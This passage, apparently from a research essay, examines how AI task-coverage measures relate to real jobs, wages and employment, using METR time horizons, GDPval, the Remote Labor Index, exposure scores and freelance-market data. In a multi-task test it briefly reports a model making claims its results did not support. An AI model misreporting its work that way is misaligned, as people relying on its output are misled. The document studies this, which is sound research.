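Hours are easier to understand than points on a benchmark. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* also calls them a common currency for very different kinds of tasks. An evaluator can compare debugging a program with preparing a tax return by how long each takes a skilled person, even though the two tasks share no grading criteria.

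This could make economic task coverage much easier to measure. If an evaluator knew how long every task in the economy took people, and one curve related task length to a model's success rate on all of them, the evaluator could calculate coverage without testing each task. The task durations estimated by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, described in the first section, could supply the lengths. But the accuracy of the calculation would depend on the assumptions that longer tasks are harder for AI, that the human times are accurate, and that results on software apply to other work.

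### Whether twice as long means twice as hard

Even within METR's tasks, difficulty does not rise steadily with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It estimated the relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time from the data, rather than assuming a straight line.

Researchers found that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, and follows close to a straight line outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model could pass through the flat range after only a small improvement in ability.

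Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, makes the broader objection that no measure of AI provides a true interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same increase in temperature. Nobody has shown that each doubling of a horizon is the same increase in ability, so an exponential trend in horizons is not enough to conclude that ability itself is growing exponentially. The objection matters less to an employer, who mainly wants to know which tasks the model can do.

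METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share the work. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Counting this way is sensible for measuring difficulty, but much long paid work is closer to the maths problems. A bookkeeper's 20 hours of invoices might consist of hundreds of short tasks, and a model with a 10-minute horizon could do most of them.

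### How accurate the human times are

METR averages only the successful human attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. If one person finishes a task in four hours and two others give up after eight, METR records four hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

Other errors could be larger. If every human time were wrong by as much as people's times typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

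The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because an error that doubles all the human times also doubles every model's horizon, which does not change the growth rate. One possible exception, which ErnestScribbler could not test, is that METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the hard tasks would look too short, and horizons would be growing even faster than METR reports.

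Modelling choices for very long tasks had a smaller effect, at least in early 2026. METR (2026) estimated in a March note that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

METR thinks its task times probably overstate how long ordinary work takes, because the people it hires have never seen the project before. It compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the code might finish a two-hour METR task in half an hour, so an employer who compares a model's time horizon with an experienced employee's working day will overestimate what the model can do.

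*BRIDGE* (2026) proposes using models' performance on a task to predict how long it takes people, instead of running new human studies. This would save a lot of money, but it requires a stable relationship between how long tasks take people and how difficult they are for AI. Because the predictions assume this relationship, an evaluator could not use them to test whether it holds for a new kind of work.

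### Task length on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both recorded how long tasks took professionals, so their data can be used to test time horizons outside METR's software tasks. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates fell as tasks got longer, as a time horizon would predict. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as tasks took people longer. The time-horizon model fitted the RLI data poorly, and the Center decided to keep reporting the automation rate.

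Predictions for other work based on GPT-5's curve for software can be far off. The curve gives a 35% chance of success at five hours, the median length of GDPval's public tasks. GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval, but the match is partly luck, since beating an expert's work is a different standard from passing a software test. At 11.5 hours, the median for the RLI, the curve gives 21%, about 12 times GPT-5's actual score of 1.7%.

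The patterns most likely differ because GDPval's office tasks are more alike, so a longer one usually means more material and more chances to make a mistake. RLI projects vary so much that the kind of work can matter more than the length. The Center for AI Safety notes that transcribing music can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while some digital art or coding that would take a person hours takes models minutes.

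Mixing kinds of work can hide an effect of length entirely. Suppose a benchmark has 100 short projects and 100 long ones, and the AI is much better at coding than at music:

| | Short projects | Long projects |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 4 of 80 succeed (5%) | 0 of 20 succeed (0%) |
| Coding | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) | 16 of 80 succeed (20%) |
| All | 14 of 100 succeed (14%) | 16 of 100 succeed (16%) |

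Longer projects are harder in both fields, yet the overall success rate rises with length because a larger share of the long projects are coding. A similar change in the mix of projects could explain the RLI's flat line. If so, a single horizon for all remote work would not be useful, though a separate horizon for each kind of work might still be.

The RLI also has few successes to analyse. Claude Fable 5 had only 38, and the older models had even fewer. If evaluators divided the 240 projects into four equal groups by length, the margin of error for Fable 5's success rate in each group would be about 9 percentage points, so a modest decline on longer projects could go unnoticed. Fable 5.2's much higher score should make a better test possible, but the Center's analysis predates it.

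Some projects may also take professionals a long time without being hard for AI. A freelancer can spend hours placing objects in a 3D scene or adjusting an animation frame by frame, and a program can do much of this in seconds. In GDPval, experts may have put more effort into the deliverables for longer tasks, which would make their work harder for AI to beat. Neither study separates these explanations, so they remain guesses.

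### Horizons for other kinds of work

People often use METR's chart to make predictions about much more than software tasks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely the chart has spread on social media, where posts often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks are mostly software, and its human completion times are for people with little context. Real jobs also involve other people and results that no program can score. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that performance dropped substantially when results were judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

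METR has also estimated horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different absolute horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If so, a model could have a horizon of a week for programming and a few minutes for some kinds of office work. Acknowledging this range answers the criticism that METR treats software as typical, but the range also means that the headline horizon can't serve as a general measure of coverage.

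The November update included some work that depends more on judgement. Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. An extrapolation to September 2026 gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This figure comes from converting scores on Epoch AI's general capability index into horizons, not from a METR measurement. Naam calculates that it is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. When Naam compared horizons for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41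 for Google.

The comparison is good evidence that real research work is harder for AI than clean benchmark tasks of the same length. The exact ratios are less reliable, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If 15% of GPT-5's tasks were impossible and it followed its usual curve on the rest, its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to about 5, while its 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was at the others.

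## From tasks to whole jobs

Economic task coverage counts tasks as if they were independent. In a real job, a mistake in one task often spoils the next, and a person still has to do whatever the AI system can't. A system that can do 90% of a job's tasks may therefore be unable to do the whole job.

### Errors that multiply

Suppose a piece of work has 20 steps, a system gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of getting through all 20 is:

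0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

An evaluator who required 90% reliability would count all 20 steps as covered. But the system would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time to finish the whole sequence 90% of the time.

A mistake in real work doesn't always end the job, because people and AI agents can catch it and go back. If the system detected half of its mistakes and retried those steps once, its chance of finishing would rise to 59%. If it detected all of them, the chance would be 95%.

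In usage data, success rates also fall more slowly with task length than simple multiplication predicts. For a January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude estimate from transcripts whether it had succeeded and how long the work would have taken a person. For requests that customers' software sent directly to the model, success fell from about 60% on tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. If each hour of work carried an independent 60% chance of success, only 8% of five-hour tasks would succeed. Success fell even more slowly in ordinary chats, where users can correct Claude as they go. But people probably avoid bringing Claude tasks they expect it to fail, so these rates are likely too high for work in general.

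### The work left to people

Let *a* be the share of a job's hours that AI takes over, and *r* the time people spend instructing and checking it, as a fraction of the hours it replaces. Then:

Speed-up = 1 / (1 − a + a × r)

If AI takes over 90% of the hours in a job and its work needs no checking, the remaining 10% still limits the job to ten times its original speed. GDPval's experts took about 27% as long to review a deliverable as to produce one. With that much checking, automating 90% of the hours makes the job only 2.9 times as fast.

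Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the company has run into this limit. By August, Anthropic's employees were directing AI agents that worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced. Many now build tools to monitor the agents instead.

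Workers can lose their jobs even when bottlenecks keep AI from doing all of the work. A tenfold speed-up means one person can do the work of ten. If customers want no more of the product than before, nine of the ten could lose their jobs, even though AI still can't do the last tenth of the work. If lower prices bring in ten times as many orders, all ten stay. The outcome depends on demand, which task coverage doesn't measure.

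### When tasks depend on each other

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), uses the model to argue that when machines make some steps more reliable or cheaper, the remaining human steps become more valuable, because a failure there now wastes more good work.

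*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds that a worker who hands over one task has more time for the others. A simplified example shows how much this can matter. A worker has 30 hours for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together. A machine can do any of the tasks at a quality of 7, compared with 10 for a worker who splits the hours evenly.

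| Tasks the machine does | Worker's hours on each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 |
| One | 15 | 7 × 15 × 15 = 1,575 |
| Two | 30 | 7 × 7 × 30 = 1,470 |
| All three | None | 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 |

If a task counts as covered only when the machine matches the worker at it, the machine's coverage is zero. Yet using the machine for one task raises output by 58%. Using it for a second task, at which it is equally good, lowers output slightly. An evaluator who scored the tasks separately would miss both effects. Gans and Goldfarb also find cases where a firm gains only by automating several tasks together.

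They conclude that when tasks depend on each other in this way, exposure scores, which average over tasks, overstate how many workers AI will displace. This result is theoretical and depends on the assumption that task qualities multiply. The assumption fits a surgical team better than a call centre, where a badly handled call does little harm to the next one.

The order of the tasks also affects how much time AI saves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as one "chain". Say a job has six half-hour steps, AI can do three of them (50% coverage), and each handover takes a person 20 minutes of instructing and checking. The person saves 70 minutes if the three steps are next to each other, because one handover is enough, but only 30 minutes if they alternate with human steps,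 because each then needs its own handover.

It can even make sense to give AI a step that a person does better, if that step is in the middle of a chain and taking it back would mean another handover. Demirer and colleagues found that existing AI use is consistent with their model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones.

### Work that is on no list

O*NET has some tasks for supervising and coordinating, but no list can include everything a job requires. For example, someone has to notice that a client hasn't been in touch, decide that this matters more than the report due on Friday, and take the blame if that decision is wrong. In the five-task economy, "Contracts" covers ten hours of drafting but not finding out that the client needs a contract.

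When Anthropic asked Claude users what AI would never be able to do in their jobs, they most often named judgement, awareness of context and reasoning about the situation. Some, especially those with at least 15 years' experience, also named building trust and managing people. This experienced group put the share of their tasks that AI can do about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did.

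Workers have a reason to believe their own experience is irreplaceable, so their belief is weak evidence about what AI can't do. Hiring decisions are somewhat better evidence, because employers bear the consequences of their mistakes. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic now emphasize autonomy and judgement more, relative to technical expertise.

### What exposure scores predict

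Exposure scores are the most common way to get from tasks to jobs. The usual score follows Eloundou and colleagues in giving a task 1 if a language model alone is enough, 0.5 if the model needs extra software, and 0 otherwise. Alex Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* recounts their best-known finding, that language models could affect at least 10% of tasks for about 80% of US workers and at least half of tasks for about 19%.

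The scores date from early 2023 but predict well where people use AI. Anthropic found that tasks scored 1 made up 68% of Claude usage, while tasks scored 0 made up 3%.

Task exposure scores have done worse at predicting what happens to jobs. Anthropic compared them with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found no correlation. Its own measure, based on observed usage, did slightly better. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every additional 10 percentage points of usage. But these projections are also forecasts, and Anthropic notes that past ones added little predictive value beyond extending existing trends. An earlier study scored jobs by how easily firms could move them abroad and classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs had grown healthily.

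One reason is that losing tasks can make a job either more or less specialised. Autor calls this the "exposure paradox", according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. If a machine takes over a worker's supporting tasks, the worker can concentrate on the expert part and may earn more. If it takes over the expert part, many more people could do the remaining work.

Anthropic's January report describes how jobs would change if they lost the tasks that Claude already does. Travel agents would lose more skilled work, such as itinerary planning, and keep ticketing and payments. Property managers would lose less skilled work, such as bookkeeping, and keep negotiating. Under Autor's theory, wages would fall and employment would rise for travel agents, while the reverse would happen for property managers. An average exposure score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

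### Comparing the usage indices

Usage indices are based on what people do with AI, but their estimates of how much of each job involves it differ. An early Anthropic report found AI use in at least three quarters of tasks for about 4% of occupations. The same kind of calculation gave the 0.4% in Somerstep and colleagues' index, mentioned in the first section.

The tenfold difference probably reflects the data more than the economy. Somerstep and colleagues used about 790,000 work-related chats from a project that offered free access to ChatGPT, some with models as old as GPT-3.5. Because they had fewer conversations than Anthropic, they adjusted the number needed for a task to count. Their index also gives the most weight to the arts, while Anthropic's gives the most to computing, which makes sense because many programmers use Claude. Both indices show surprisingly little use in law. Neither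 figure is a reliable estimate for all workers, but both suggest that people rarely used AI for nearly all of a job's tasks.

Counting tasks also doesn't show how much of the workday each one takes. Anthropic therefore calculated what it calls effective coverage, which weights each task by the time workers spend on it and by how often Claude succeeds at it. O*NET lists nine tasks for data entry workers. Claude usage covered only two of them, but one of the two, typing in data from documents, is most of the job, so these workers have one of the highest effective coverage scores. Microbiologists rank lower on effective coverage than on task count because Claude usage covered half their tasks but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

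Most occupations with very high task coverage scored lower on effective coverage. Anthropic warns that even 90% task coverage does not necessarily mean a large effect on the job, because Claude may fail at some covered tasks, or the uncovered tasks may include the longest ones.

### Tests closer to a whole job

Few researchers have tested AI on a whole job. Somerstep and colleagues came closer by linking up to three O*NET tasks into one workplace scenario. Kimi-k2.5 usually got the overall workflow right, but it did well on every measure in only a small share of the almost 5,000 scenarios. In a second version, the request left out important details, which a simulated user could supply. This setup helped the model complete the workflow, but the model also called software less accurately and made more claims that the results didn't support. Kimi-k2.5 also played the user and simulated the software,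 so the test doesn't closely reproduce a real office.

TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024, places an agent in a simulated software firm with internal websites and simulated colleagues to message. The best agent in its first results completed 24% of 175 tasks. This setting is richer than a single prompt, but the tasks are still separate, so a mistake in one does not affect the others.

In spring 2025, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and took unusual orders, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money. With newer models and better tools, the shop had mostly stopped losing money by the end of the year.

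A shop's profit reflects everything the manager does, including work nobody thought to list. It also depends on luck and on how many customers try to trick the manager, so one shop can't give a precise score. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are more useful as examples of how to test AI on a whole job than as a guide to what AI can do now.

### Employment in exposed occupations

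If AI were already doing whole jobs on a large scale, employment in exposed occupations should be falling. So far the clearest declines are among young workers. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll data, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations fell 3.8% a year, or about 12% in total between November 2022 and April 2026. In the least exposed occupations, employment of the same age group rose by about 7%. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations grew only about one percentage point a year more slowly than in the least exposed.

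Young workers' employment also did worse in occupations where people tend to hand tasks over to Claude completely. The lab found no clear relationship between young workers' employment and use in which people work alongside the model. One would expect this pattern if AI were replacing some junior work, though young people are only 7.4% of the workers in the sample.

Other researchers dispute the cause. The lab's own summary of the debate includes these findings:

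- Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply in firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not.
- Humlum and Vestergaard saw the same age pattern in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI.
- Lambert and Schindler could explain the fall in junior hiring by how suitable the jobs were for remote work.
- Tucker found that some of the decline may have begun before ChatGPT came out.

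The Danish result is the hardest to explain if AI is the cause, because a firm's use of AI should then matter. It is not decisive, since employees may use AI without encouragement and firms may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do.

Unemployment figures show even less. In March, Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, using data that could have revealed a difference of about one percentage point. It did find that young people were about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though this result was barely statistically significant. People who aren't hired may go back to school or stay in another job, so unemployment figures may not count them.

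In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described reduced hiring but few layoffs. At Anthropic, junior positions fell from 27% of technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻. About a third of the company's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

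Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of Anthropic's technical staff while the company tripled in size in a year. If the technical staff tripled too, the number of junior employees roughly doubled. So the number of junior jobs probably didn't fall, even though young applicants had a smaller share of the openings.

The bottleneck argument plausibly explains why young workers would be affected first. Junior staff do more of the clearly specified work that AI is good at, while senior staff decide what needs doing and check the results. The argument also suggests that fewer people may learn to check work, since they usually learn by first doing it, and no current employment figure would show this problem.

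### Whether use follows benchmark gains

If a benchmark measures useful ability, people should use a model more for the kinds of work where its score improved most. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published on 2 December 2026, tested this with data from the company's business customers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that between April and November, requests to OpenAI's most capable models grew 3.5-fold per active user, while all requests grew 1.4-fold.

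OpenAI's researchers then compared 19 types of department, such as engineering and sales. The share of requests going to the most capable models tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12% of the variation in usage growth. With only 19 departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

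The result is encouraging for GDPval, but it doesn't show that benchmark gains come before use. To show this, researchers would have to follow the same departments through several releases and check whether a benchmark gain in one release predicts growth in use afterwards. They would also need to know whether the extra requests succeeded.

People are giving AI bigger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew almost tenfold. That share is based on the tasks people submitted, whether or not Codex finished them.

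### Slow adoption or inflated scores

High benchmark scores and modest employment effects are compatible with two quite different views of AI's ability.

On the first view, AI can do the work and firms are slow to use it. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, lists reasons why AI's abilities don't lead directly to its use, including costs, missing data, rules about how a firm may use AI, and managers' beliefs. Firms may also have to redesign jobs before they gain much, as the companies Anthropic interviewed often had to for the most valuable uses. If this view is right, coverage scores give early warning of effects on work that will grow even if the models stop improving.

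On the second view, the scores overstate what AI can do in a job, because the tasks are too tidy and failures have too few consequences. Anthropic's estimates give this some support. When its researchers accounted for how often Claude fails, the implied boost to US labour productivity growth fell from 1.8 percentage points a year to about 1.0.

Firms that have already adopted AI thoroughly should help distinguish between the two views, since slow adoption can't explain weak results there. At Anthropic, code submissions per engineer rose fivefold in six months, and individual employees produced more after they took up new AI tools. That favours the first view, at least for software. But Anthropic sells the tools, its staff are unusually good at using them, and the amount of useful software may not have grown as much as the amount of code. Anthropic also kept hiring, so even a large gain in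 output per person needn't reduce employment.

Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work supports the second view. Epoch AI faced few of the usual obstacles to adoption, because it wanted to hand the tasks over and had prepared them for the models. Even so, no model reliably met its standard. The tasks were mostly research and design, where good work is hard to specify. The first view therefore seems more convincing for programming, and the second for jobs where much of the work is deciding what a good result would be.

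## Wages as a yardstick that moves

An AI system's wage-weighted coverage can fall because the system succeeds. If the system makes office work cheap, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, and the system's share of the total shrinks too. How much this matters depends on where evaluators get their prices and what they want the score to measure.

### How benchmarks price a task

GDPval prices a task by multiplying the time an expert takes to do it by the median hourly wage in the occupation. Prices for the public tasks range from $12.59 to $4,114, with a mean of $398. Patwardhan and colleagues give these prices to describe the tasks but do not weight the headline win rate by them, so the cheapest task counts as much as the most expensive.

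Weighting by price would make the score depend heavily on a few long tasks. In the full set of 1,320 tasks, the median task is worth $147 and the most expensive is worth $32,029. The most expensive task alone would account for about 6% of a price-weighted score.

Pricing by the hour also makes slow work more valuable. If a bookkeeper learns to close the accounts in four hours instead of eight, the price of the task halves, although the company gets the same accounts.

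The Remote Labor Index uses freelance fees instead. These work out to no more than $24 an hour, whereas GDPval's public tasks average $42. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of work, which probably explains some of the gap. GDPval also uses US wages, while freelancers on a global marketplace compete with people in countries where pay is much lower.

### What goes into a wage

US crossing guards earn a median of $36,370 a year and air traffic controllers $137,380 (Autor and Thompson, 2024, *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*). Both jobs consist largely of preventing collisions. Controllers earn more partly because directing aircraft is harder and partly because few people have the training and certification. If both work the same hours, wage weighting makes an hour of the controller's work count almost four times as much as an hour of the guard's.

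Pay also depends on things unrelated to how hard the work is. In the five-task economy from the first section, the system covers 54.5% of the work by wages, which counts as "most". If the government drops a rule that only licensed lawyers may draft contracts, and the hourly wage for drafting falls from $80 to $40, coverage falls to 48.3%. If instead the rule stays and the nurses' union wins a 25% raise, coverage falls to exactly 50%. In both cases the system no longer counts as doing most of the work, though its abilities and the work haven't changed.

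Location and demand have similar effects. The same system would score differently in a country where lawyers earn little more than nurses, or if an epidemic raised nurses' pay.

### A system that lowers its own score

The most awkward price changes are those the AI system itself causes. Suppose competition between the system's suppliers cuts the price of its three tasks to a tenth of what it was, and nothing else changes.

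| Task | Spending before | Spending after | System performs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | $800 | $80 | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | $600 | $60 | Yes |
| Customer email | $400 | $40 | Yes |
| Bedside nursing | $1,200 | $1,200 | No |
| Cleaning | $300 | $300 | No |
| Total | $3,300 | $1,680 | |
| Coverage | 54.5% | 10.7% | |

The system still drafts the same contracts and keeps the same books, but its coverage at current prices has fallen by four fifths. At the original prices, its coverage is still 54.5%.

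Rankings can change too. A robot that could only nurse would cover 36.4% of the economy at the old prices and 71.4% at the new ones. It would overtake the office system even though neither system's abilities had changed.

"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because people usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) notes that demand may even grow enough for employment in an industry to expand. Let *A* be the original spending on the tasks the system performs and *B* the spending on the rest. If the price of the system's tasks changes by a factor *f* and the quantity people buy by a factor *q*, then:

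Coverage at current prices = fqA / (fqA + B)

If people respond to the tenfold price cut by buying ten times as much office work, *fq* is 1 and coverage returns to 54.5%. If they buy even more, coverage rises above its original level. The score at current prices therefore depends on demand for contracts and email as well as on what the system can do.

### Old prices or current prices

Economists face the same choice when they measure growth. A Laspeyres index of output values goods at the prices of a base period, and a Paasche index values them at current prices. The results can differ a lot when some prices fall sharply. In 1996 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped using fixed base-year prices for its main measure of growth, partly because computers had become much cheaper and valuing them at their old prices gave them too much weight.

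AI coverage weighted by base-period prices measures how much of the work people paid for in, say, 2026 a system can do. This is better for tracking progress, because the score changes only when the system's performance does. Coverage weighted by current prices measures how much of today's spending goes on work the system can do. An investor estimating the market for a new system would want to know that, as would a student choosing a career.

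A current-price score alone is a poor measure of ability, because a low score could mean that the system is weak or that it has lowered the price of the work it does. Economists often take the geometric mean of the two kinds of index, but here that would give 24%, which is not an answer to either question.

### Pay for the work that machines can't do

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen pointed out that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did when it was written. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because otherwise they would leave for industries where productivity has grown. Work that resists automation therefore tends to become more expensive compared with everything else, which economists call the Baumol effect.

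If nurses' and cleaners' pay rose by half after the tenfold price cut, coverage at current prices would fall further, from 10.7% to 7.4%.

But the Baumol effect depends on workers having better-paid alternatives. If AI replaces bookkeepers instead of making them more productive, some may look for cleaning jobs and push cleaners' pay down. Fewer could move into nursing, which requires a licence. Pay could then rise for nursing and fall for cleaning, even though AI covers neither task.

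### Tasks that did not exist before

The list of tasks changes as well as their prices. Autor, Chin and colleagues found in *New Frontiers* that most current US employment is in kinds of work that have emerged since 1940. Autor and Thompson (2026) point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. An evaluator who still used a list from 1940 could report very high coverage even though the list omits much of today's work.

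AI is likely to create new tasks. If the five-task economy then needs ten hours of work at $80 an hour to check the system's contracts, and the system can't do that work, its coverage at the original prices falls from 54.5% to 43.9%.

New work also tends to pay well at first. *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes a wage premium for scarce new skills that fades as more people learn them. Weighting tasks by wage would therefore exaggerate a new task's importance in its early years, when an AI system is least likely to have learned it.

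### Why automation raises some wages and lowers others

Autor's theory, introduced in the section on whole jobs, is that automating part of a job can raise or lower the pay for the rest. Autor and Thompson (2025) tested it in *Expertise*, using 303 US occupations between 1980 and 2018.

In "Expertise", Autor and Thompson measured the expertise a task requires by the vocabulary of its description, assuming that specialised work needs rare words that mostly occur in one field. They then compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost or gained. Wages rose and employment fell in occupations that lost their less expert tasks, because fewer people could do the remaining work. The opposite happened in occupations that lost their more expert tasks.

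Their main example is two clerical jobs that computers changed greatly. Software took over the simpler parts of accounting clerks' work and left the problem-solving. It took over the harder parts of inventory clerks' work, such as computing prices, and left the counting and stocking.

| | Accounting clerks, 1980 | Accounting clerks, 2018 | Inventory clerks, 1980 | Inventory clerks, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
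| Real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | $14.30 | $12.43 |
| Employment | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Pay for one hour of everyone's work | $21 million | $20 million | $8 million | $18 million |

The last row is the product of the first two, and it roughly determines an occupation's weight in a wage-weighted score. It barely changed for accounting clerks, although employment fell by about a third. For inventory clerks it more than doubled, although machines had taken over the most skilled part of the job.

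Automation isn't the only possible cause. The growth of online shopping presumably created many of the inventory jobs, and Autor and Thompson acknowledge that demand for accounting clerks' work may have reached its limit. The pattern across 303 occupations is better evidence than either example.

The number of tasks a machine takes over isn't enough for evaluators to predict how automation will change the wage weights in a coverage measure. They would also need to know whether the remaining work is the hard part or the easy part.

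### What freelance prices show in 2026

Freelance marketplaces are useful for tracking these changes because clients set a new price for every project. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork published on 10 November 2026, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets. Both companies benefit from this finding, since OpenAI sells AI systems and Upwork earns money from freelance contracts.

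AI-related freelance projects seem to be mostly bigger, not better paid. Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related postings than for other postings in the same line of work and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5% higher. Freelancers on AI-related hourly contracts worked about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. A benchmark that weighted projects by fee would therefore give AI-related ones about 50% more weight, while one that weighted them by hourly rate would treat them almost the same as other projects. The study shows associations, so it doesn't establish whether AI caused the projects to grow.

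The 1.5% is far below the 34% hourly earnings premium that Upwork (2026) reported in July for freelancers doing AI work. The July figure is for earnings, while the later study used the rates that clients posted. AI work may also be more common in fields that already pay well, which the later study took into account.

Upwork's results also show that prices and quantities can move in opposite directions. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of contracts for generative AI and creative production was 90% higher than a year earlier, while average revenue per contract was 13% lower, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). Total revenue from these contracts therefore rose by about 65%. If spending on the three office tasks in the five-task economy rose by the same percentage, coverage at current prices would rise from 54.5% to 66%.

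Elsewhere on the platform, job posts fell in 2025, by 32% for writing and 20% for translation. Huxiu attributes this to clients now doing many small jobs themselves with ChatGPT. A client who does this still gets a translation, but the freelance fee is no longer counted in the economy's total.

Pay may also be becoming a worse guide to skill. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand in the categories most exposed to AI fell by about 7% and shifted towards cheaper freelancers. Education, experience and client ratings became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. If clients care less about expertise where AI is strongest, fees there will probably reflect the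 difficulty of the work less closely.

### Unpaid and badly paid work

Wage weights give unpaid work a value of zero. This is why, in the section on definitions, the system's coverage rose to 85.7% when relatives took over the nursing.

Economists who want to include household work usually value it at its replacement cost or its opportunity cost. The replacement cost is what it would cost to hire someone to do the work, and the opportunity cost is what the person doing it could have earned in the same time.

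| Value of an hour of the relatives' care | Value of 30 hours | System's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because nobody pays for it | $0 | 85.7% |
| $15, the cost of hiring someone at a cleaner's wage | $450 | 70.6% |
| $40, the cost of hiring a nurse | $1,200 | 54.5% |
| $80, the pay a relative gives up as a lawyer | $2,400 | 40.0% |

Replacement cost seems better for measuring coverage, since a patient needs the same care whatever the relative's profession. But the choice between a nurse and a lower-paid carer still changes the score by 16 points, and an evaluator would have to decide how skilled the relatives' care is.

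Weighting tasks by wages often gives badly paid work little weight compared with how demanding it is. Cleaning a cluttered home is tiring for people and, as the robot tests showed, very hard for machines. Teaching the system to do all 20 hours of cleaning would add 9 percentage points to its wage-weighted coverage, while the ten hours of contracts account for 24. If tasks were weighted by hours, cleaning would account for 20 points and contracts for 10. A developer who wanted to raise the wage-weighted score would therefore have little reason to work on cleaning.

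Giving low-paid work a low weight is reasonable if the score is meant to show how much income AI could affect. It is harder to defend in a measure of how general a system is. A later section discusses whether pay is a sound guide to intelligence.

### Fixed baskets, hours and output prices

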